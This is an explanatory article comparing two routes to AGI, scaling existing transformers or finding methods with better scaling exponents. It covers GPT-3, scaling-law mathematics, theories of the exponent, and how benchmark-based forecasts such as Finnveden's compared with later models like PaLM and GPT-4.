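# Two routes to AGI: scaling existing transformers or finding methods that scale better

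## The question and where it came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive work. Forecasts of when it will arrive differ widely, partly because forecasters disagree about what to extrapolate. Some extrapolate the performance of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, to larger training runs and estimate how large a model would have to be to count as general. Others expect AGI to depend on undiscovered methods that would gain more from each increase in computing power than transformers do, just as transformers gained more than the networks they replaced. The debate took its present form in 2020, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3.

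### GPT-3 and the compute law

A language model predicts text. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that it gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Brown, Mann and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model that used all its parameters on every token. They trained it on 300 billion tokens.

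Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-3's training compute was 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Multiplying these six operations by GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens gives approximately that total.

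GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its input, with no further training. It answered 71.2% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA correctly this way, ahead of systems that other researchers had trained specifically for such questions. But it scored near chance on a test of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues had trained eight models of one design, from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Performance on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size, which was the more important result for forecasters. The design was almost unchanged from GPT-2, the previous model.

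The transformer is a neural network design from 2017. Its central operation is attention. For each token, the network computes how relevant every earlier token in its window is and draws information from the relevant ones. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens. During training, a transformer can process all the tokens of a passage in parallel. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which led language modelling before the transformer, processes a passage one token at a time and carries information forward in a memory of fixed size.

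Researchers score both kinds of network by their loss, the average error in predicting the next token. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of one half costs 0.69 and a probability of one tenth costs 2.30, so lower is better. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how loss falls as compute, parameters or data grow. A few months before GPT-3, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had published one for transformers:

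L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

L is the loss and C is the training compute, assuming the developer picks the best model size for the budget and has plenty of data. C₀ is a fitted constant, and the power, 0.050, is the scaling exponent. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4%, multiplying it by ten lowers the loss by 11%, and halving the loss takes roughly a million times the compute. Returns diminish predictably. The fit held over eight orders of magnitude, and GPT-3 and its smaller versions followed the trend for two more, with at most a slight bend.

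The law cannot hold forever, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can remove the loss this causes. This part is called the irreducible loss, and the rest is the reducible loss. Later scaling laws usually add the irreducible loss as a separate term, so the exponent describes how fast the reducible loss shrinks. Kaplan and colleagues had no such term in their formula, but they noted that the curve must level off, and they calculated where their own equations began to contradict one another. They put that point near 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times GPT-3's compute, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way.

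Some of the law's details have also changed. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend added compute mostly on model size, making the model five times larger and using only twice the data for every tenfold increase in compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes GPT-3's great size to this advice. A team led by Jordan Hoffmann revised the advice in 2022. There is no accepted explanation of why loss follows a power law, according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), so anyone who extends the curve is relying on a pattern that has held so far.

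### Enlarge what exists, or find something better

The best-known argument for scaling existing models is *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay Gwern wrote in response to GPT-3. The hypothesis is that intelligence consists of simple neural units and simple learning rules applied to varied experience at very large scale. The strong form holds that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they only need to train larger and larger versions of it, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the data. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a sceptical essay, quotes another writer's blunter claim that the architecture needed "might already be available".

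Gwern's argument is based on a model's loss, measured here as the bits of information it needs to pin down each character of text. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Knowing the frequencies of letters brings that down to about 5, and knowing spelling to between 3 and 4. At around 2, the sentences start to make sense. People manage about 0.7. (These figures are illustrative.) The early savings are large and come from shallow regularities, but later ones are tiny. A perfect command of "he" and "she", for example, is worth less than 0.02 bits per character. By then the model has learned the shallow regularities, so further savings have to come from keeping track of who is alive, what a freezer does to ice cream, or where an argument is heading. To predict every text as well as a person does, a model would have to learn whatever people use to predict it.

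The argument is logically hard to fault, but Gwern admits that it had never been convincing on its own, since it gives no reason to think that real training would get that far. GPT-3 provided that reason. A plain design, trained in a plain way, had become a hundred times larger without leaving the curve, and had gained abilities that nobody built into it. Two years later, Gwern's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* reported that the curves still had not bent, and that automated searches for better architectures had wasted compute compared with enlarging a standard model. The essay also suggested that attention might be dispensable at scale. A note added in 2025 concedes that the attention-free networks in question remained clearly inferior, so the choice of architecture still mattered.

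People who favor looking for methods that scale better can accept all of GPT-3's results. Their case starts from the fact that the transformer was itself a discovery. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, which kept up with transformers on the early tokens of a passage but fell behind on later ones. Even a careful forecaster who extended the LSTM's curve in 2016 would have been extending the wrong curve, and nothing about the transformer's curve shows that a better one won't be found. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* argues that because nobody understands what makes an architecture good, nobody has grounds for calling the transformer final. It predicted a successor soon and listed candidates, but none has displaced the transformer, which is stronger evidence against the predicted timing than against the argument.

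Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, attributes it in *Algorithmic progress in language models* to better architectures, better optimisers and other innovations. Most estimates also include gains from better data. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to match the old method's performance. For some methods, that factor is the same at every scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. It helped the small networks of 2016 and still helps large ones now. For other methods, the factor depends on scale. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, helps large models a good deal but small ones only a little.

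Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* sets out a reading on which the apparently steady stream of past algorithmic improvements came largely from a few changes, above all the move from LSTMs to transformers, whose advantage grew with compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also describes a gap between the two designs that grows with scale. On this reading, a forecast that only extends the current curve leaves out the main source of past progress, and a better forecast would model the arrival of the next such method.

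The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. Gwern thought GPT-3's architecture was already obsolete and expected better ones, but also thought that LSTM-like networks would probably have worked in the end and that transformers matter mostly because they are more efficient. The camps disagree about how much such efficiency gains matter. If a better method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, doing without it delays AGI. But if the saving grows with compute, AGI may be unreachable on any budget without the better method.

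### Two meanings of "asymptotic"

Discussions of better-scaling methods often use the word "asymptotic", which describes how something behaves as a quantity becomes very large. In the dispute over routes to AGI, that quantity is training compute, and the question is how loss falls as it grows. Asymptotic scaling efficiency is how fast a method improves with compute at large scale, measured mainly by the scaling exponent. In computer science, "asymptotic" more often describes how the computation a program needs grows with the length of its input. Transformers have a well-known weakness here because every token attends to every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the total computation for attention. The same change only doubles the computation an LSTM needs.

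A method can do well in one sense and badly in the other. The LSTM needs less compute than the transformer on very long texts, but it makes poorer use of them, and the transformer replaced it.

The compute needed to run a model can still affect the loss curve, because operations used for attention are not available for more parameters or more data. The size of this effect depends on the length of the context. Kaplan and colleagues estimated the operations needed to predict one token as 2N + 2 × layers × context × width, where N is the number of parameters, the context is the number of tokens in the window, and the width is the number of values the network holds for each token. The second term is for attention. GPT-3 had 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a window of 2,048 tokens, so attention added between 1% and 2% to the first term. The two terms become equal at about 147,000 tokens, and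 at a million tokens attention would take nearly seven times as many operations as everything else. A method that greatly reduced the compute needed for long contexts would have changed little for GPT-3, but it could lower the loss per unit of compute for models that work with whole books or code repositories. If contexts keep lengthening as models grow, the advantage would grow too, and it would look like a better exponent on a chart of loss against compute. Kaplan and colleagues left the attention term out of their compute counts and warned that their law might be misleading for very long contexts.

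### Three questions that often run together

"Will scaling get us to AGI?" can mean at least three things, and people who appear to disagree are sometimes answering different ones.

One question is whether a transformer could suffice in principle, with no limit on compute or data. Gwern's argument from prediction implies that it could. Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, were more doubtful. They pointed out that the training objective gives every token equal weight, trivial or not, and that it rewards prediction, whereas a useful assistant has to act towards goals. They thought that scaling up pure prediction would probably hit limits, and they suggested adding images and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Developers have since moved in that direction. After pretraining, the long phase of learning to predict text, they now use post-training,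 which includes reinforcement learning among other methods, to make the model useful and able to reason. The question now concerns models that, unlike the text predictors of 2020, are trained to do more than predict text.

Scaling could work in principle and still be impractical. Computer scientists have long known of algorithms that would solve any problem on a computer larger than the universe, and Gwern worries that scaling might similarly require more text than exists, or an absurd number of further orders of magnitude. Whether scaling would suffice at an affordable size is therefore a separate, quantitative question. Gwern's rough extrapolation, which assumed that people make about half GPT-3's prediction error, put human-level prediction at 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, or some $10 trillion at 2020 prices. Cheaper chips and algorithmic progress both lower that cost. Forecasters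 often account for algorithmic progress by using effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since some base year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* has a separate input for algorithmic progress, alongside investment and hardware. Even forecasts built on scaling, then, usually assume that methods will keep improving.

The two sides also disagree about which route will reach AGI first. Someone can believe that a vastly enlarged transformer would be an AGI and still bet on a new method, because researchers may find the method before anyone can pay for the enlargement. Conversely, the sceptic in the dialogue *Will scaling work* doubts that there will be enough data for transformers, but does not expect a new architecture to solve the problem. It would have to improve the use of data by more than the step from LSTMs to transformers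 did, and LSTMs date from the 1990s. It is also hard to judge which route has succeeded, because the laboratories that enlarge transformers constantly modify them. If an AGI turns out to be a transformer with ten years of alterations, the name of the architecture will not settle who was right. A better test would be whether those alterations saved the same share of compute at every scale or a share that grew as the models did.

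## Theory: how a better exponent differs from a constant saving

A new method can change either of two constants in a scaling law. Changing one gives a saving that stays the same at every scale, and changing the other gives a saving that grows. With the irreducible loss as a separate term, the law is

L(C) = E + A·C^(−a)

The scaling law L(C) = E + A·C^(−a) gives the lowest loss that a method reaches with training compute C. E is the irreducible loss, a is the scaling exponent, and the coefficient A sets the size of the reducible loss, A·C^(−a). On a log-log plot of reducible loss against compute, the law is a straight line with slope −a.

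### Shifting the curve and tilting it

Suppose a new method needs k times less compute than the old one at every scale. With compute C it reaches the loss that the old method reaches with kC, which is E + A·(kC)^(−a). This multiplies the coefficient A by k^(−a) and leaves the exponent unchanged. On the plot, the line shifts left by log k and stays parallel to the old one. Because exponents are small, even a slightly lower line means a large saving in compute. With an exponent of 0.08, cutting the reducible loss by 10% at every scale is equivalent to having 3.7 times the compute.

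A method with a different exponent, b, tilts the line. To find its compute-equivalent gain, let B be its coefficient and let C′ be the compute with which it matches the loss that the old method reaches with C:

B·C′^(−b) = A·C^(−a)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by the result gives the gain:

f(C) = C / C′ = (A/B)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain this way, as a function of compute, whereas earlier work used a single number. If the exponents a and b are equal, C cancels and the gain is constant. If b is larger than a, the gain keeps growing as compute grows.

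In an invented example, the old exponent is 0.08, the new one is 0.10, and both methods have the same reducible loss at 10¹⁷ FLOP. The gain is then (C / 10¹⁷)^0.2.

| Compute with the old method (FLOP) | Compute the new method needs (FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 10¹³ | 0.1 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁷ | 1 |
| 10²² | 10²¹ | 10 |
| 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 100 |

Halving the reducible loss takes about 5,800 times as much compute with the old method (2^12.5) and 1,024 times as much with the new one (2^10). Below 10¹⁷ FLOP the new method is worse, so a researcher who tried it only on small models would reject it. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers may be overlooking real methods for this reason.

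Even above the crossing point, a better exponent is hard to recognise. At 10¹⁸ FLOP the new method's reducible loss is only 4.5% lower than the old one's, a gain of about 1.6. A researcher could not tell from that single measurement whether the gain at 10²⁷ FLOP would still be 1.6 or would be 100. One test is enough to measure a constant saving, as Forethought points out, but a saving that depends on scale has to be measured at many scales.

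The formula assumes that both methods approach the same irreducible loss, E. Gundlach and colleagues assume this because they treat E as a property of the text, and they use 1.9 for every network they compare. The old method might instead level off at a higher loss. No amount of compute would then take it below that level, so the gain at lower losses would have no finite value.

Compute savings can also grow with scale when the architecture stays the same. One example is the switch from Kaplan and colleagues' advice, which was to spend added compute mostly on model size, to the newer advice to increase parameters and data together in the best proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the savings from this switch, assuming the law that Hoffmann's team fitted in 2022 is correct. In that law, one part of the reducible loss shrinks as parameters grow and another shrinks as data grow. Under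 the older advice, data grow only as C^0.27, so the data part shrinks roughly as C^(−0.076) and dominates at large scale. Under the newer advice, the whole reducible loss shrinks roughly as C^(−0.154). By this formula, the switch saves little compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 7 at 10²³. Gundlach and colleagues do not class the switch as a simple change of exponent, because the older advice produces a curve that bends on the log plot.

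### Why measured progress depends on the reference method

The table calculates the gain from the old method's compute. In practice, nobody trains the old method at the largest scales once a better one exists, so analysts know the new method's compute and have to estimate what the old method would have needed. In terms of the new method's compute, C′, the gain in the example is (C′ / 10¹⁷)^0.25, where the power is b/a − 1 instead of 1 − a/b.

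Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, the gain in the example grows by a factor of 4.1^0.25, or 1.42, a year. A laboratory that adopted the new method and then only bought more computers would appear to make 42% algorithmic progress every year. After a decade, its methods would look 34 times more efficient. An analyst who used the new method as the reference instead of the old one would find no progress.

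Gundlach and colleagues give a less artificial case. They consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Compared with LSTMs, the series gains about 63% a year in efficiency. But compared with ordinary transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, it is twice as efficient throughout, so the yearly gain is zero. They took the factor of two from other research and assumed that it is constant. Both growth rates are correct, even though they describe the same models.

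Savings that grow with scale might help explain a puzzle described in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter. If software efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two models' algorithms do not differ very much. The newsletter attributes this mismatch partly to gains that grow with scale and partly to better training data, but says neither explanation is likely to be enough alone.

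A forecaster can go wrong by assuming that algorithmic progress comes simply with time. In the example, if growth in compute slowed from 4.1 times a year to 2 times, apparent algorithmic progress would fall from 42% a year to 19%, so a forecast of effective compute that kept the 42% would be too high. The forecaster would also be wrong to expect the gain over the old method to continue as a gain over current models, which already use the new method.

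### What sets the exponent

Making the scaling curve steeper requires a better exponent. It is not obvious that a new architecture can provide one, because several theories trace the exponent to the training data.

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) relates the scaling exponent to the number of dimensions in which the data vary, and *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) develops the idea. A photograph with a million pixels is a point in a space of a million dimensions, but real photographs occupy a small part of that space, where a much smaller number of coordinates, d, is enough to specify a position. A trained network fills in the gaps between its training examples, so its error on a new case depends on how far away the nearest example is. Halving that distance in every direction takes 2^d times as many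 examples, so the distance shrinks as D^(−1/d), where D is the number of examples. For networks that approximate a smooth function with many flat pieces, the loss shrinks as roughly the fourth power of the distance. This gives an exponent of about 4/d, so an exponent of 0.1 would correspond to about 40 dimensions. The argument for parameters is similar, because a larger network can divide the space into more pieces.

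Bahri and colleagues tested this by training networks on data generated by another network, which let them choose d. The exponents were close to 4/d. The relation was less clear on standard image collections, but changes to the data still had the kind of effect expected from the theory. Adding noise to the images changed the exponent strongly. Merging the image categories into broader ones, which changes the task but not the images, made no visible difference.

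In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) start from skills instead of geometry. They suppose that prediction depends on many separate facts and skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and that a network has either learned a given skill or not. In their model, the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and networks learn the most common skills first. A network that has learned n skills still makes errors wherever it needs a rarer one. Adding up the frequencies of the rarer skills gives a reducible loss proportional to n^(−α).

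If every skill uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to network size and the exponent for parameters is α. A skill must also appear some minimum number of times in the training data. Rare skills need much more text to reach that minimum, so the exponent for data is lower, at α/(α+1). If a developer keeps size and data in balance, the same assumptions give an exponent of α/(α+2) for compute. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent for parameters of 0.083 in a family of small language models. That would make the exponent for compute 0.04, not far from the 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found.

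The theory works well on an artificial task that Michaud and colleagues built from 500 subtasks of unequal frequency. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues sorted 10,000 of a small model's predictions into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill, and measured how group size fell with rank. The slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, while the theory requires −1.08. They also found that most tokens become easier to predict gradually as models grow, and they say their riskiest assumption is probably that all skills are discrete. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power-law frequencies that Michaud and colleagues had assumed, and suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel.

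Neither formula for the exponent includes any property of the network. In the skills theory, a better architecture might store each skill in half as many parameters, or learn it from half as many examples. Either change would halve that requirement at every scale, so it would lower the coefficient without changing the exponent. Changing the data could change the exponent, which is one reason researchers have tried to improve it by selecting data.

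Under both theories, a different architecture could still improve the exponent. In the first, the exponent depends on the dimension of the data as the trained network represents them, and a different network might represent them in fewer dimensions. Bahri and colleagues found that networks which learn their own features (the internal quantities they compute from an input) have noticeably better exponents than networks with random features. They suggest that automated searches for better architectures could target the exponent. The skills theory assumes that rare skills are harder to learn only because they are rare. A method that could build rare skills out of common ones would need fewer examples of the rare ones, and its advantage would be greatest at large scale, where the skills left to learn are rare.

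### Can the architecture change it?

The most specific theory for language, given in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026), predicts an exponent from measurements of the text. The correlation between two tokens falls with the distance n between them as n^(−β). In a sample of P tokens, chance produces spurious correlations of about P^(−1/2), so a model can use a distant token only when the true correlation is larger than that. The usable distance therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)). Uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, shrinks towards its limit as n^(−γ). Substituting the usable distance for n gives an exponent for data of γ/(2β).

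They measured both quantities in a collection of simple children's stories and in Wikipedia articles. The predicted exponents were 0.185 for the stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia. When they trained transformers on growing samples of each, the loss fell at about those rates. The match is striking because they did not adjust the formula to fit the learning curves. But their models could use only a few tens of tokens of context. The exponents also apply when data are the only limit, so they do not describe how loss falls with compute.

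The formula holds only for networks that quickly learn to use whatever context the data make usable. Cagnetta and colleagues expect shallow networks not to meet this condition and to have much worse exponents. They think many deep architectures may meet it, and would then share an exponent and differ only in their coefficients. They call such a group a universality class, a term from physics. They also raise the possibility of an undiscovered class with larger exponents.

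Their reason for thinking so is an earlier experiment on artificial languages. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) generated sentences by repeatedly expanding each symbol into two others, with the same rules applying everywhere in the sentence at each level. They trained transformers and convolutional networks to predict the last symbol. A convolutional network applies the same parameters at every position, so it can use a rule learned in one place everywhere, whereas the transformers had to learn the rule separately for each place. In one of the languages, each further level of structure took a transformer about 16 times more data and a convolutional network about 4 times more, so the convolutional network's exponent was twice as large (1 instead of 0.5).

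Two further comparisons tie the difference to the shared parameters. When the researchers removed the sharing but kept the rest of the convolutional design, the slope of the later part of the curve matched the transformer's. When they trained the transformer with a different optimiser, its curve shifted sideways but kept the same slope. So an architecture can change the exponent when its structure matches that of the data. The match here was close to perfect because the researchers had designed the convolutional networks around the grammar. Natural language has no such tidy tree structure, and nobody knows whether it has another regularity that transformers fail to exploit.

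The training method can also affect the exponent. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, solved a simplified model in which a network either keeps the features it starts with or adapts them during training. Adapting them leaves the exponent unchanged on easy tasks and raises it on hard ones. Where fixed features give an exponent of 0.5 for training time, adapted features give 0.67, and the ratio of the two exponents approaches two as the task gets harder. Transformers already adapt their features, so this improvement has already been made. The result is still a counterexample to the idea that the data alone determine the exponent.

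Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, reject the premise that the exponent comes from the data. They derive it from three general features of how language models work:

- A language model's last step, the softmax, turns scores into probabilities. As the model grows confident in the right tokens, the signal for further learning fades, and this part of the loss shrinks as the cube root of training time.
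- A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another. The resulting loss is inversely proportional to the network's width.
- The layers mostly do similar work and average out one another's errors. The resulting loss is inversely proportional to the number of layers.

Combining these in the best proportions gives a reducible loss that falls as C^(−1/6), an exponent of about 0.167. Liu and Gore find that this agrees with published results for two families of transformers. In their theory, data and most changes of architecture affect only the coefficients, and they expect the same of mixture-of-experts models. They present the theory as a hypothesis that needs more testing. If it is right, changing the exponent would require changing one of the three mechanisms, and they think that studying these may lead to a better class. They also suggest that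 exponents depend on the data early in training and become universal later, which would reconcile their theory with the one based on text statistics.

Existing measurements do not settle the matter. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for small transformers, while Hoffmann's team found 0.154 using different text and a different tokenizer. The difference may come from the data, or the small models may not have reached their final slope. This difference is more than twice the one Gundlach and colleagues found between transformers and LSTMs, whose exponent was 0.067. To measure how architecture affects the exponent, researchers therefore have to train the competing designs on the same data.

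## Forecasts that extend the curves of existing models

Brown and colleagues had reported benchmark scores for all eight of their GPT-3 models. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, published in December 2020, Lukas Finnveden extrapolated from these scores to estimate how much larger a model of the same kind would have to be to score near the maximum on almost all the benchmarks.

### From loss to benchmark scores

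The benchmarks fell into eleven categories, including translation, factual questions, reading comprehension, arithmetic and unscrambling words. In one category, adversarial natural language inference (ANLI), people had written the questions to fool a language model. Finnveden rescaled the scores so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the best possible result. He had to guess the best possible result, and he set it about 5% above human performance where he knew that figure.

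Finnveden plotted benchmark scores against the logarithm of each model's loss, then used Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws to calculate how much compute a lower loss would require. Plotting scores against model size would have been misleading because Brown and colleagues had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, which was more than was efficient for the small ones. The extra training raised the small models' scores, so a line through the scores would have risen too slowly. Finnveden's method assumes that two models with the same loss do equally well on the benchmarks, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text while the other is large and trained on little.

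To calculate the cost, Finnveden had to choose between two of those laws, which contradict each other not far beyond GPT-3's compute. He chose the one that takes account of limited data, because a model has to read each token at least once:

L(N, D) = [(N₀ / N)^0.74 + D₀ / D]^0.103

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and N₀ and D₀ are fitted constants. One training pass over the data takes 6ND operations. The compute C needed to reach a given loss is smallest when D grows as N^0.74, so C grows as N^1.74. Ten times the compute is then enough to train a model 3.8 times larger on 2.7 times as much text. The loss falls as C^(−0.044), slightly more slowly than the C^(−0.050) of the other law.

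Scores in most categories rose in nearly straight lines at similar rates, and GPT-3 scored about as well as one would predict from the smaller models' scores. Scores on arithmetic and unscrambling stayed flat and then rose sharply. Finnveden suspected that these were narrow tasks that a model can do reliably once it learns how. ANLI scores had barely begun to rise.

A straight line cannot continue past the maximum score. Finnveden expected scores to follow an S-curve, starting near chance, improving rapidly, then slowly approaching the maximum. But no one can tell from noisy early points where such a curve will bend, so he fitted both straight lines and S-curves that bend at the halfway mark. He thought the lines would be too optimistic above 90%. The S-curves were his median guess, though he suspected they were a little pessimistic because the scores showed no sign of bending yet.

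### The price of near-maximum scores

Finnveden concluded that near-maximum scores would take at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would cost about $1 billion. He thought 100,000 to a million times would more likely than not be enough, at $100 billion to $1 trillion. By the formula above, a model trained with that much compute would have hundreds of trillions of parameters. The human brain has about 200 trillion synapses, and Ajeya Cotra's median estimate for the size of a transformative model, covered in the next section, was similar. Finnveden then divided the cost by ten for better software, after allowing for possible data shortages, and by ten again for cheaper hardware over the following five to ten years, which left $1 billion to $10 billion.

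Text was the other constraint. Common Crawl, the largest public collection of web pages, held a little over a trillion usable tokens. Finnveden thought that books, more of the web and private text could increase that at least tenfold. Beyond that, lower-quality data might make training up to ten times more expensive.

He did not equate near-maximum scores with AGI. None of the benchmarks tested long-term planning or the ability to come up with new scientific ideas. He expected a model with such scores to automate much of customer service and routine assistance, but probably not most economic activity.

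A few months earlier, Andy Jones had argued in *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) that companies could already afford a training run 100 times larger than GPT-3's. The computing for GPT-3 had cost about $5 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent around $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion or so on capital investment, so even $1 billion for one model was plausible. Jones used "overhang" to mean that the ability to build much more powerful AI had existed for some time and nobody had noticed. He expected GPT-3 to set off projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months".

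Jones also listed obstacles that money might not remove quickly. GPT-3 had needed chips worth about 1% of NVIDIA's quarterly data-centre sales, so several companies scaling up a hundredfold at once could exhaust the supply. Connecting 500,000 chips is also much harder than connecting 500. In the comments on Jones's post, Gwern suggested that OpenAI's rivals lacked conviction. In Gwern's view, DeepMind expected to build AGI piece by piece, modelled on the brain, and Google's other AI group wanted practical products.

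Jones was right that companies could afford it but wrong about how soon they would do it. Two years after GPT-3, Gwern reported that several organisations had built their own GPT-3s. Google's PaLM, from 2022, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, so it used about eight times GPT-3's compute. The next big step was GPT-4, in March 2023. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, puts the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 at two years and nine months.

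### How the extrapolation fared

In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), Finnveden compared PaLM with the S-curves he had fitted to GPT-3 and its smaller versions. PaLM's average score was right on the curve. PaLM scored above the curve on SuperGLUE, a standard suite of language tests, and below it on factual questions and on completing passages. Finnveden gave the average little importance because he had weighted the categories arbitrarily and had to infer PaLM's loss from its size and data. He also noted that PaLM should have scored above the curve, because methods had improved for two years and the curve assumed no improvement.

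He added GPT-4 in 2023, though OpenAI had published its scores on only four of the benchmarks. GPT-4 scored above the curve on school science questions and below it on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, but its average was again on trend.

Another forecast, made in February 2023, was too low. It used scaling laws to estimate GPT-4's loss and predicted that the model would get about 20% of the questions wrong on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. GPT-4 got 13.6% wrong. *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* puts the error at 8.7%, measured on the score. A reader replied that counting mistakes is fairer when scores are so close to the maximum, and that the forecast had predicted about 50% more mistakes than GPT-4 made.

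Some of the old benchmarks now have little room left for improvement. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports scores of about 88 on DROP for current models before post-training, where GPT-3 scored 36.5. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short description, the same models score 86 to 88, against GPT-3's 79.3. These gains did not require hundreds of trillions of parameters. GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion, and Erdil notes that the leading models of late 2024 were about ten times smaller.

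Finnveden overestimated model size partly because Kaplan and colleagues' scaling laws favoured larger models over more data. Hoffmann's team corrected those laws and showed that models could reach a given score with less compute, which moved forecasts based on benchmarks earlier. The correction had the opposite effect on Cotra's forecast, which started from a number of parameters, because each parameter now needed more data. When Finnveden recalculated that forecast, its median compute rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

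Researchers have since tested the link between loss and task scores directly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that scores sometimes have a straight-line relationship with a transformed version of the loss, but often do not, and that some get worse as models grow. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) found the same variety of patterns across 66 tasks. In its tests, S-curves like those Finnveden used missed the true accuracy by 3.56% on average, compared with 1.99% for a neural network trained on past results.

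Short extrapolations directly from compute work well. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute to within three percentage points on average. Longer extrapolations are less reliable. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), forecasts on one benchmark were useful only when the largest model in the fit was within about two orders of magnitude of the target, whereas Finnveden was extrapolating over three to six.

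Abilities that appear suddenly, as arithmetic did in GPT-3, are especially hard to forecast because small models that all score zero leave no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the models hints, since even small ones can solve some problems with enough help. It fits accuracy to both compute and the amount of help, then calculates what a larger model would score without any.

### Would a lower loss make models smarter?

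In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger nostalgebraist accepted most of the case for scaling but questioned how quickly a falling loss would bring human abilities. He suggested that the abilities that matter for AGI might depend on the last small fraction of reducible loss, and that reaching it might take 100 orders of magnitude more compute.

Sharma and Kaplan's geometric theory suggests one way scaling might slow down. The data might vary widely in a few dimensions and only slightly in many others, like a pancake. Once a model had learned the wide dimensions, further gains would have to come from the many narrow ones, and the scaling exponent would be worse.

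Enthusiasts replied that GPT-3 was already smarter than GPT-2. nostalgebraist doubted that the benchmarks showed this. BERT-Large, a transformer 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most tasks after researchers trained it on them, while GPT-3 worked from examples in its prompt. Those examples may do little more than tell the model which task to perform. For instance, a hundred sentence pairs can show a model that someone wants a translation but are too few to teach it French. A larger model's higher score therefore reflects both greater ability and better guesses about what the tester wants. This also affects Finnveden's curves, because he used the scores from prompts with examples.

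nostalgebraist expected larger models to make the same kinds of mistakes less often. They would automate routine language work and remain weak at abstract reasoning.

Another blogger, janus, replied in a comment that making fewer mistakes can be a qualitative change. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one serious mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 0.003% of such tasks. At 99% per step it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% about 90%. A small improvement in prediction can therefore turn a useless system into a dependable one. nostalgebraist answered that writing ordinary text also takes many steps, yet its quality improves smoothly. The argument applies only while a model's reliability on a task is passing through that range, though nostalgebraist granted that this might explain the jump in arithmetic.

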